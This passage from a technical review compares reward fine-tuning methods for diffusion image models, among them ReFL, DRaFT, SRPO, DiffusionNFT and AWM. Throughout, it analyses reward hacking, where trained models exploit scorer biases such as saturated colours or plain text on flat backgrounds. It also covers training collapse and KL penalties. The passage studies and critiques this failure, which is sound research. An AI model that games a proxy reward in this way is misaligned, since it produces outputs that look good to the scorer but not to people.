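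ReFL, the earliest of the three main methods from 2023, avoids backpropagating through the full chain of denoising steps. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, ran the sampler without gradients to a random point among the last 10 of 40 steps. The model then predicted the finished picture in one step, and the reward gradient passed through only that step. They chose late steps because ImageReward's scores were uniformly low for pictures predicted during the first 15 steps, and reliably separated good pictures from bad ones only after about step 30. They also mixed in the pretraining loss to prevent rapid overfitting.

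Clark and colleagues tested how many denoising steps DRaFT should backpropagate through. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HPSv2 as the reward and measured the HPSv2 score on test prompts.

| Final steps that carry the gradient | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 1, with extra noise draws (DRaFT-LV) | 0.354 |

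Gradients exploded as the number of steps increased. Limiting their size helped the 50-step version considerably but did not close the gap. The one-step gradient was also nearly at right angles to gradients through more than 30 steps, so the short and long versions change the weights in almost unrelated directions.

It remains unclear how many denoising steps to backpropagate through. Prabhudesai and colleagues got a higher HPSv2 score with a random number of steps (3.30) than with the last 10 steps (3.14) or only the last one (2.91). These scores measure only how effectively each version raises the proxy reward. Xu, Liu and colleagues found training on the last step alone very unstable, but it worked well in DRaFT.

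More recent methods keep the early steps but cut the links between them. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) first generates an image without gradients and stores its path. It then reruns a few randomly chosen steps with gradients and treats everything else as constant. The simplest version, FlowBP-Sparse, replaces the product in brackets with 1. The update ignores how later steps would respond to an earlier change, but the gradient can't explode through the chain, and memory use depends only on the number of steps rerun.

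Ignoring those responses seems to lower the score only slightly. On FLUX.1-dev, FlowBP-Sparse raised HPSv2.1 from 0.302 to 0.408, compared with 0.412 for a version that keeps one link and 0.390 for DRaFT-LV. PickScore, ImageReward and two UnifiedReward scores also rose under every method. The instability of long chains therefore looks largely solvable. It is less certain that the images are free of reward hacking, because these held-out metrics are related to the proxy and the main results include neither human ratings nor a measure of variety.

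### Do the last steps encourage hacking?

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that training only the last denoising steps makes reward hacking more likely, because those steps refine colour and texture, where scorers have known biases. They say that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed ones.

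Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off AlignProp's trained matrices at different points in sampling and saw the usual pattern, in which early steps shape an image's content and late steps shape its detail.

However, the same network handles every step, so training on the last one changes the others too. In DRaFT, the new weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to change the images substantially. Training on the last step can also improve composition. Wang, Niu and colleagues found that DRaFT-LV raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.68 and its accuracy on two-object prompts from 77% to 86%. Shen and colleagues used the same base model and scorer but saw GenEval fall from 0.68 to 0.64, so the effect depends on details of training.

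### Recovering a clean image in one step

SRPO, the method that Shen and colleagues introduced in September 2025, can train at any noise level without a chain. The difficulty at early steps is that a one-step prediction from a very noisy image is too poor to score. SRPO avoids it by starting with a finished image $x_0$ and adding noise $\epsilon$ that the trainer has chosen. Because the trainer knows the noise, subtracting it recovers the image exactly. To give the model some influence, the trainer uses the model's noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ for a small share $\Delta$ of the subtraction:

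$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-(t-\Delta)\epsilon-\Delta\hat\epsilon}{1-t}=x_0+\frac{\Delta}{1-t}(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$$

At $t=0.95$, where the image is almost pure noise, an ordinary one-step prediction has $\Delta=t$ and multiplies the model's error by 19. Using $\Delta=0.025$ multiplies the error by only 0.5, so the scorer rates a recognisable picture. The scorer's gradient passes through one network evaluation.

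Under this formula, the shortcut's gradient measures how the score would change if the finished picture changed slightly, but it leaves out how a different early step would have altered the layout through the rest of the sampling.

Shen and colleagues call this part Direct-Align. To test the choice of steps, they used it to train three models with PickScore, one on the noisiest quarter of noise levels, one on the cleanest quarter and one on all levels. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three results and marked the worst as hacked if it looked too smooth, too saturated or short of detail. The model trained on the cleanest quarter was marked as hacked much more often than the one trained on the noisiest quarter, and training on all levels also led to considerable hacking. This is good evidence that late steps are riskier, although the test doesn't show whether the three models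 reached the same PickScore.

SRPO also changes the reward. It scores the same picture with two versions of the prompt, one with a desired term such as "realistic" and one with an undesired term, and uses the difference between the scores as the reward. If the scorer gives reddish pictures higher scores whatever the prompt, that bias largely cancels out.

The main experiment trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation, which covered 500 prompts. The last three columns give the share of images rated excellent.

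| Method | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | GPU-hours | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.289 | 0.678 | – | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 16 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 24 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 480 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 16 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 5.3 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

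Direct-Align did worse than the original model on all three human ratings, so access to the early steps was not enough to prevent hacking. Nearly all of SRPO's advantage came from the new reward. Part of that advantage probably comes from the choice of terms, since SRPO trained explicitly for realism, which the annotators then rated. Shen and colleagues report no reward hacking with SRPO, but when they used it to train for a cyberpunk style, which was rare in the scorer's training data, some images had grid-like artefacts.

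### Adversarial examples and sharp rewards

An adversarial example is a picture with tiny, often invisible changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Attackers usually find these changes by following the classifier's gradient, and direct-gradient training similarly follows a scorer's gradient. To demonstrate this, Clark and colleagues rewarded images of a bear, dog or mouse for being classified as a cat. The model added cat-like textures but mostly kept the animals' shapes.

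A simple example shows why following the scorer's gradient is risky. Suppose quality depends on one number $x$, and the scorer gives $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the slope is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, so at most points the ripple determines the gradient's direction. If a policy gradient compares two images one unit apart, their scores differ by between 0.98 and 1.02, so the ripple has little effect. A real image has hundreds of thousands of numbers, and many small ripples can add up to a large false gain.

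*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) measures this risk as sharpness, the largest drop in score within a small distance $\rho$ of an image. During DRaFT training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations don't establish a cause, because all the measurements came from a single training process in which sharpness and image quality could both have changed for other reasons.

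Their remedy, RSA-FT, trains on nearly the worst score in the neighbourhood instead of the score at the image itself. It moves the image a short distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x_0,c)}{\|\nabla_x r(x_0,c)\|}$$

For small $\rho$, the score at $x_0+\delta$ is about $r-\rho\|\nabla_x r\|$, so maximizing it penalizes steepness. RSA-FT also changes the diffusion model's weights in a way that lowers the score, calculates the gradient with both changes in place, and then applies the update to the original weights. It does not require retraining the scorer.

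Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with HPSv2 as the reward. One of these, DRTune, trains on denoising steps spread along the trajectory and blocks gradients between them. Each cell in the table below gives the score without RSA-FT, then with it. The paper has conflicting ImageReward scores for ReFL and DRTune, and the table uses the ones from its ablation.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
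|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.93 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.84 → 0.90 |

RSA-FT improved AlignProp most. Without RSA-FT, AlignProp's PickScore was below the original model's even though its HPSv2.1 had risen, which suggests reward hacking. But RSA-FT also raised HPSv2.1 by 7 points, so much of the benefit may come from making a badly unstable method train properly. The gains for ReFL and DRTune were small, and smaller still on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev.

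Changing only the image or only the weights usually gave most of the benefit, although with DRTune either change alone slightly lowered PickScore. RSA-FT did not consistently keep the model closer to the original. The FID between the fine-tuned and original models' images fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune. Participants in a 17-person study preferred the images made with RSA-FT, but Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive. They did not compare RSA-FT with a policy-gradient method.

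### Are policy gradients less prone to hacking?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) made the main case for policy gradients in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, they suspected that direct-gradient methods hack the reward more readily because they have access to its gradient.

In theory, access to the scorer's gradient affects how fast the model trains more than what it learns. With a smooth scorer and the same SDE sampler, a policy gradient and a gradient backpropagated through the full denoising chain have the same average, because both estimate how the expected score changes with the weights. The policy gradient is much noisier, so training with it may take longer to find a small flaw in the scorer. Methods that backpropagate through only some of the steps have a different average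 gradient, and training with them may favour different flaws.

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score, 1.29, but its images were over-detailed and had fine-grained noise. The policy-gradient model and DRaFT can be compared fairly evenly because their scores were close, at 0.85 and 0.82. Human raters preferred the policy-gradient images, which also had a higher aesthetic score (5.92, against 5.65 for DRaFT and 5.78 for the original model).

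The policy-gradient run also included the pretraining loss, which keeps a model's outputs close to ordinary images, so the type of gradient may not explain the difference. Raters' second choice was reward-weighted training on the original model's images, which raised ImageReward only to 0.44. Raters may have preferred these two models partly because they had changed less.

In Shen and colleagues' comparison, however, avoiding the reward's gradient did not protect DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method, from reward hacking. It reached almost the same HPSv2.1 score as ReFL and DRaFT-LV, but its overall human rating fell between theirs and its GenEval score was the lowest of the three. They also noticed excessive gloss and heavy outlines in its images. Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, so the exact ranking may not carry over to other implementations. The oversaturated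 images in *Pref-GRPO* also came from policy gradients.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that people preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's in 82% of comparisons for quality and 64% for fit to the prompt. This is weak evidence about reward hacking at equal reward, because DDPO had raised the HPSv2 score on test prompts only from 2.86 to 2.93, while AlignProp had reached 3.32.

Training with direct gradients is faster. AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that DDPO reached in about 23 hours. On FLUX, Shen and colleagues saw visible changes within 30 training steps, compared with more than 100 for GRPO. A developer who uses direct gradients therefore has to check the images much more often to catch hacking at the same stage.

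## Does training without the trajectory stop the instability and the hacking?

Forward-process methods train faster than Flow-GRPO, often several times faster, but they can still collapse and still hack their rewards. Unlike direct-gradient methods, they need only a number from the scorer, so they can train directly on GenEval's object count.

### From a finished image to an update

Each round starts with a group of scored images for every prompt, which any sampler can generate. The trainer blends each finished image $x_0$ with fresh noise $\epsilon$, as in pretraining, and the model predicts the velocity at the resulting noisy image $x_t$. The target velocity is $u = \epsilon - x_0$. The update moves the prediction towards $u$ if the image scored above its group's average and away from $u$ if it scored below.

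*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM) does this with the pretraining loss itself. Write $e_\theta = w(t)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-u\|^2$ for the model's weighted error on one noisy image. AWM minimises

$$-A\,\exp(e_{\text{old}}-e_\theta) + \beta\, w(t)\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The exponential is an importance ratio for the finished image, estimated from the ELBO. AWM updates the weights only once per batch, so the ratio is always 1 at the moment of the update, and the gradient of the first term is just $A$ times the gradient of the error. For a good image, this lowers the error, as further pretraining on that image would. For a bad image, it raises the error, and since an error can grow without limit, this push has no natural stopping point. The second term, a KL penalty, has to restrain it. The reference in that penalty is a moving average of the model's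 own recent weights, not the pretrained model.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, build the restraint into the loss. They convert each score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. They then mix the current model's prediction with that of $v_{\text{old}}$, the model that made the images, in two ways:

$$v^+ = (1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}} + \gamma\, v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}} - \gamma\, v_\theta$$

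The loss is $r\,\|v^+-u\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^--u\|^2$. When $\gamma=1$, $v^+$ is the current prediction and $v^-$ is its reflection through the old prediction. Pulling the reflection towards a bad picture's velocity pushes the current prediction the opposite way.

For a single noisy image, the loss is lowest when the model predicts

$$v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\gamma}\,(u - v_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose one number in the array has a correct velocity of −1.2, and the old model predicts −1.0.

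| $r$ | Target with $\gamma=1$ | Target with $\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (good image) | −1.16 | −2.6 |
| 0.5 (average image) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 (bad image) | −0.84 | +0.6 |

The target is always a finite distance away, even for a bad image. A small $\gamma$ puts the target far beyond the correct velocity, and the optimiser covers only part of that distance. Zheng and colleagues found that training was stable with $\gamma$ near 1, and they used 0.1 when they wanted the reward to rise faster.

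After each round, the old model's weights become $\eta$ times their previous values plus $1-\eta$ times the current model's weights. With $\eta=0$, the old model becomes an exact copy of the current one.

### Which change saves the time?

Methods such as DiffusionNFT differ from Flow-GRPO in several ways. To find out which difference matters, Choi and colleagues varied the training objective, the probability estimate and the sampler separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table shows their results for the simplest objective, a policy gradient with no clipping and no division by the standard deviation. GenEval was the reward, and the other columns are held-out metrics.

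| Probability estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.240 | 0.83 |
| Recorded steps | SDE with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 0.263 | 1.15 |
| ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.252 | 0.75 |
| ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 | 0.281 | 1.19 |

The choice of objective made little difference. Three other objectives, including GRPO with its clipping, scored between 0.94 and 0.96 with the ELBO and an ODE sampler. Repeated runs of the same method differed by about 0.01, so these gaps are weak evidence that any one objective is better.

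The time savings were much larger. Training reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours when it combined the ELBO, an ODE sampler, and an objective that replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the old model. Flow-GRPO took 423 GPU-hours. The plain policy gradient on recorded steps reached only 0.93 after about 750 GPU-hours.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the ELBO estimate is the dominant factor, but much of the speedup in their timings came from the sampler. The ELBO with an SDE sampler was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, while the ELBO with an ODE sampler was 4.68 times as fast. Both needed a similar number of prompts, but the SDE sampler took 40 steps to make a clean image and the ODE sampler took 10. The ELBO does help directly, because the SDE version was faster than Flow-GRPO even though each of its images took about twice as much computation (40 network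 evaluations, against 20 for Flow-GRPO's ten guided steps). Its larger benefit is that it allows the ODE sampler, which methods that train on recorded steps can't use.

With the sampler unchanged, switching from recorded steps to the ELBO did not clearly improve the results. GenEval and ImageReward fell slightly, while PickScore and HPSv2.1 rose. That run was also the only one in the study that needed a cap on gradient size to stay stable.

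### Why the speed-ups range from 3 to 35

Published speed-ups over Flow-GRPO vary by a factor of more than ten.

| Source | Model and reward | GPU-hours, new method against Flow-GRPO | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 90 against 423 | 4.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues | SD 3.5 Medium, four rewards | – | 3 to 25 |
| *Advantage Weighted Matching* | SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | – | 16.5 |
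| | SD 3.5 Medium, text | 22 against 416 | 19 |
| | SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 28 against 956 | 35 |
| | FLUX.1-dev, text | 40 against 344 | 8.5 |
| | FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 50 against 339 | 6.8 |

The reported speed-ups vary partly because they depend on the target score. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, AWM reached a PickScore of 23.11 in 28 GPU-hours but needed 992 to reach 24.03. The speed-up will be very large if it is measured at a score where the new method is still improving quickly and the old one has nearly levelled off.

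The speed-up depends just as much on the baseline. On PickScore, Flow-GRPO took 956 GPU-hours with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, but 339 with FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion. AWM was 35 times faster than Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion and 6.8 times faster on FLUX. Flow-GRPO had a smaller gain to make on FLUX, but most of the difference between the two speed-ups still comes from its slow run on Stable Diffusion.

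A method's results can also differ greatly between laboratories. Choi and colleagues report that their method is twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT on GenEval, which would make DiffusionNFT only about 2.3 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. When they ran AWM themselves, it reached only 0.89 on GenEval, whereas *Advantage Weighted Matching* reports 0.985. A roughly fivefold speed-up on GenEval is the most reliable of these figures, because it is based on repeated runs and comes with a breakdown of its causes.

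The starting scores need the same care because they depend on whether the model uses classifier-free guidance. Choi and colleagues report a rise on GenEval from 0.24 to 0.95, while Liu and colleagues start from 0.63 with the same model. That model scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it, and guidance raises its text accuracy from 0.12 to 0.59. Nearly everyone uses this model with guidance, so more than half of the apparent gain from 0.24 only recovers what guidance already provided.

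Zheng and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to a similarity between guidance and their loss. Guidance pushes the prompted prediction away from the unprompted one, much as their loss pushes the model towards good images and away from bad ones, so training can build the effect of guidance into the weights. A model that no longer needs guidance makes each image with half the computation. However, Choi and colleagues describe in their appendix testing on GenEval with a guidance weight of 4.5. If they measured the final score that way, it should be compared with a starting score of 0.63.

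### What still makes training collapse

Zheng and colleagues found several ways to make DiffusionNFT fail:

- Without the term for bad images, the reward collapsed almost at once.
- With $\eta=0$, so that the old model was always an exact copy of the current one, the reward rose quickly and then collapsed.
- Giving more weight to nearly clean images also led to collapse. Choi and colleagues had similar trouble with the ELBO's theoretically correct weights, which rise steeply at low noise.
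- On text rendering, the usual schedule for $\eta$ was unstable, and they had to let it rise as far as 0.999.

The collapse without bad images is puzzling because the theory behind DiffusionNFT implies that either good or bad images alone should move the model in the right direction. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a mismatch between the velocity the model uses when generating and the velocity implied by its own finished images. To find the implied velocity, one would add noise to those images in every possible way and average the correct velocities at each noisy image. A perfect model taking infinitely small steps would have no mismatch, but a real model does, and training on re-noised images responds to that mismatch whether or not it is related to the reward.

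For one noisy image, let $g$ be the direction that improves the reward, $e$ the mismatch, and $q$ the average value of $r$ among the finished images that this noisy image could have come from. Wan and colleagues show that the good-image term pushes the prediction by $g+qe$ and the bad-image term by $g-(1-q)e$. Together they give

$$2g + (2q-1)\,e$$

Suppose $g=0.05$, $e=0.4$ and $q=0.5$. Good images alone give a push of 0.25, most of it from the mismatch. Bad images alone give a push of −0.15, in the wrong direction. Using both cancels the mismatch and leaves a push of 0.10, all of it useful. But if $q$ is 0.8, the combined push is 0.34, most of it from the mismatch. You can already tell from a nearly clean image whether it will score well, so $q$ is furthest from 0.5 at low noise levels. This may be one reason heavy weights on nearly clean images are risky.

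Zheng and colleagues present the link to the noising process as a strength, because it keeps the model a valid diffusion model. But according to Wan and colleagues, the same link disturbs the reward signal.

The remaining disturbance needs something to hold it in check. With $d=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$, the DiffusionNFT loss is a constant plus

$$-2\gamma(2r-1)\,d\cdot(u-v_{\text{old}}) + \gamma^2\|d\|^2$$

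The last part, which Wan and colleagues call restoration, pulls the model back towards the old one. If the old model is an exact copy, $d$ is zero at the first update, so there is no pull. A lagging copy always leaves some distance between the two, so the pull never disappears.

Wan and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. When they let the lagging copy generate the images but removed it from the loss, training still collapsed, so using slightly outdated images does not stabilise training by itself. They then dropped the lagging copy and made two updates per batch, so that the second update could pull the model back towards its state before the first. Training did not collapse for as long as they ran it, but it was 15 times slower. *Advantage Weighted Matching* independently supports the explanation. In its method, the current model generates every image and only the KL penalty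 uses a lagging copy. This setup trained stably and finished slightly ahead of a version that also generated images with the lagging copy.

The lag is hard to set because too little risks collapse and too much slows learning. Settings that worked for GenEval on Stable Diffusion 3.5 were unstable when Wan and colleagues used them on FLUX.

### Back to the states met during generation

DiffusionART, the method Wan and colleagues propose, avoids re-noised images altogether. It generates images with an ODE sampler and trains on the noisy images that the sampler actually passed through. Unlike Flow-GRPO, it does not treat the individual steps as actions to repeat or avoid. For each prompt, it combines all $K$ finished images $x_0^i$ and their scores $R_i$ into one direction:

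$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i-\bar R)(x_0^i-\bar x_0)$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\bar x_0$ are the group's average score and average image. If the higher-scoring pictures tend to have a darker sky, $C$ points towards a darker sky. The trainer scales $C$ to a fixed size and shifts the velocity target at every visited noisy image in that direction. The target doesn't include the implied velocity, so it doesn't include the mismatch either.

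The trainer then makes a second update on the same rollouts. The first update has already changed the model, so the second also pulls each prediction back in proportion to how far it has drifted. A mask blocks excessive changes. This replaces the lagging copy and its schedule.

The drawback is a cruder signal, because every image for a prompt gets the same direction at every noise level. At pure noise this direction is ideal, because the noisy image contains no trace of the picture yet. At lower noise levels, the best change depends on the picture that is forming. If the high-scoring images have a cat on the left, the shared direction favours a cat on the left even in a picture that already has one on the right.

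On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART matched the efficiency of the strongest baseline without a lagging copy or tuning for each task. The gains were larger in video, where Wan and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo-13B on equally weighted rewards for visual and motion quality. DiffusionART reached the late-stage rewards of DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO-Fast, a quicker variant of Flow-GRPO, using about one-twelfth of the GPU-hours that each needed. Its final average reward was 29% higher than DiffusionNFT's and 53% higher than Flow-GRPO-Fast's.

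These scores come from the training rewards, so they are evidence of speed and stability but not of better video. If a scorer rates dark skies too highly, $C$ includes that error along with everything else the scorer rewards. Like the final method of Xu, Zhang and colleagues, DiffusionART does suggest that storing noisy images is harmless in itself.

### How a moving reference invites hacking

A lagging copy steadies training from one round to the next, but it does not keep the model near where it started. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, show how the drift builds up. They assume that each round finds the ideal solution for its current reference, which multiplies the probability of every image by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is again the score. If the result then becomes the next reference, the factors multiply, and after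 $K$ rounds

$$p_K(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{K r(x)/\beta}$$

This is the ideal solution for a single round with a penalty $K$ times weaker. Repeated rounds can therefore end in hacking even when the penalty is strong enough to limit it in one round. In the earlier example, one round at $\beta=0.2$ left garish images at 6%. Two such rounds are equivalent to one at 0.1, which brings them to 26%, and four are equivalent to one at 0.05, which brings them to 84%.

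In practice, each round takes only a few gradient steps and ends far from the ideal solution, and a slowly moving average adds less drift per round than an exact copy does, but neither limits the total drift. Zhu and colleagues also show that DiffusionNFT with a fixed reference has the same kind of ideal solution, so its loss restrains each round but not the whole run.

Their own method, Centered Reward Distillation, is another forward-process method. It measures how much better the current model predicts an image's velocity than the reference does:

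$$\hat R_i = \beta\left(\|v_{\text{old}}-u\|^2 - \|v_\theta-u\|^2\right)$$

In the ideal solution, $\hat R_i$ equals the image's reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute this constant, but subtracting the group average from both sides removes it. The loss is the squared difference between the centred $\hat R_i$ and the centred reward. When the two match for an image, that image contributes no gradient, so each round has a definite stopping point.

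That stopping point only helps if the reference lags behind the model. If the reference copies the model after every round, $\hat R_i$ resets to zero and training applies the full tilt again. But the images should come from a recent version of the model so that they resemble what it currently produces. DiffusionNFT uses a single lagging copy for both purposes. Zhu and colleagues use two copies, one to generate images and one that changes more slowly as the reference.

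In a test on text rendering, a fast-moving reference raised the reward sooner, but the trained model's distance from the original became large and erratic. Although the method never trains on a recorded step, the model ended up hacking the reward by producing plain text on flat backgrounds.

Even a slowly updated reference changes during training, so Zhu and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the frozen original. They compute the penalty from the original's guided predictions, because its unguided ones are much weaker and would pull the images towards poor quality. The penalty is stronger for images with high rewards, where exploiting the scorer is the main danger, and weaker for images that still need to improve. They acknowledge that continuing to train a model on its own images can make its output less varied.

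### Testing the claims of "no reward hacking"

In their appendix, Zheng and colleagues make the most direct comparison of hacking with and without the trajectory. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and with DiffusionNFT, both times starting without guidance.

| Model | Task score | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no guidance | GenEval 0.24, text 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
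| Original, with guidance | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.97 | 21.78 | 0.248 | 5.15 | 0.74 |
| DiffusionNFT on GenEval | 0.98 | 21.92 | 0.251 | 5.33 | 0.68 |
| Flow-GRPO on text | 0.96 | 21.94 | 0.257 | 5.18 | 0.31 |
| DiffusionNFT on text | 0.97 | 21.63 | 0.246 | 5.19 | 0.37 |

At almost the same task score, the two methods have similar held-out scores. DiffusionNFT is slightly ahead on three of four metrics after GenEval training and on two of four after text training. Whether these scores show hacking depends on the baseline. Every held-out score is higher than the original model's score without guidance and lower than its score with guidance. Users get the guided model, and compared with that, both methods raised the task score but lowered quality.

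Training on PickScore had a similar drawback. DiffusionNFT raised PickScore to 24.03, and other preference scores rose too. But the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, fell from 0.285 with guidance to 0.270, and GenEval fell from 0.63 to 0.53. With Flow-GRPO, CLIP and GenEval fell to 0.257 and 0.54.

Zheng and colleagues get much better results from a single model trained on five rewards in stages. It scores 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy, and it beats the original model with guidance on three metrics that were not used as training rewards. ImageReward, for example, rises from 0.85 to 1.49. Some of that rise comes from overlap with the training rewards, since PickScore and HPSv2.1 also measure human preference. The contrast with the single-reward runs suggests that the mix of rewards, rather than the forward process, protected the images.

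Choi and colleagues describe their GenEval result as free of reward hacking. HPSv2.1 was 0.289 in their main run, above the guided original's 0.279, but it averaged 0.269 over three runs of the same method (standard deviation 0.018). Average PickScore stayed above the guided original's (22.55 against 22.34), and the aesthetic score was about the same. These results support the weaker claim that there was little or no average loss on these metrics. For text rendering, the training reward included PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIP's score, so high values on those metrics cannot rule out hacking. Choi and colleagues did not measure diversity, and they say that doing so would strengthen their conclusions.

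*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM) reports speed-ups without loss of generation quality, but it bases them on comparisons of the training rewards. Other researchers got less favourable results. After GenEval training without guidance, Choi and colleagues measured an HPSv2.1 score of 0.242 and an aesthetic score of 4.94 for AWM, and Zhu and colleagues measured 0.235 and 5.10. Both aesthetic scores are below even the 5.13 of the original model without guidance.

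Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on both tasks. The table leaves out Flow-GRPO without its penalty.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Text accuracy | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.95 | 0.274 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.282 | 0.95 |
| AWM, no guidance | 0.91 | 0.235 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.203 | −0.64 |
| AWM, with guidance | 0.86 | 0.278 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.283 | 0.96 |
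| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.253 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.196 | −0.81 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.93 | 0.284 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.281 | 0.87 |

Without guidance, the original model already scores −0.58 on ImageReward, so AWM's −0.64 after text training is little changed, though Zhu and colleagues treat the negative scores as a sign of degraded images. Training for text accuracy does little to teach a model the general improvement that guidance provides. When Zheng and colleagues switched guidance back on for their text-trained DiffusionNFT model, it scored +0.37. The original scores 0.85 with guidance, so training did do damage, but much less than one would infer from the score of −0.81. The hacking may still be worse than the table shows, because Zhu and colleagues took the AWM and DiffusionNFT results from early in training, before the images had deteriorated further.

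Centered Reward Distillation keeps its held-out scores close to or above those of the original model with guidance on both tasks. Part of this comes from its penalty, which pulls the model towards guided predictions and so teaches it to imitate guidance whatever the reward. It also has lower text accuracy than AWM and DiffusionNFT, so the methods are not compared at equal reward.

The closest match to the trajectory-free method is Flow-GRPO with its KL penalty. Both reach a text accuracy of 0.92 and almost identical HPSv2.1 scores, though Flow-GRPO has a somewhat higher ImageReward. Both keep the model close to the frozen original, but only Flow-GRPO trains on recorded steps. On these two tasks, keeping the model close to the original seems to have limited hacking more than dropping the trajectory did.

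## How well does holding the model close to the original prevent hacking?

A penalty for moving away from the original model can prevent a lot of damage. In the GenEval runs by Liu and colleagues, the model kept its image quality with a KL penalty but not without one. A penalty is a real improvement if it gives better images at the same reward, but it may reduce damage simply by holding the reward down, which a developer could also do by training less.

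### What the KL penalty measures

Fan and colleagues made an early case for the KL penalty in 2023, warning that a model trained only on a learned reward may overfit that reward and lose skills it had at the start. Developers of language models already used the penalty to prevent this, and applied it to the whole text. Fan and colleagues argued that for images, only the finished picture's drift from the original model matters, but they had to penalise the drift at each denoising step instead.

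At each step, the penalty is the squared distance between the centres of the two models' Gaussians, divided by twice the variance, $\sigma_t^2h$. Under Flow-GRPO's sampler, the centres differ only because the predicted velocities differ:

$$\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}} = -h\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)(v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}})$$

Squaring this, dividing by $2\sigma_t^2h$ and inserting Flow-GRPO's noise level, $\sigma_t^2=a^2t/(1-t)$, gives the penalty for one step:

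$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{(1+a^2/2)^2}{2a^2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\,h\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

With the usual noise setting of $a=0.7$, the first fraction is 1.58. The second makes the penalty for the same change in velocity 81 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. The exact penalty is therefore weakest at the noisy early steps, where much of the variety between pictures arises.

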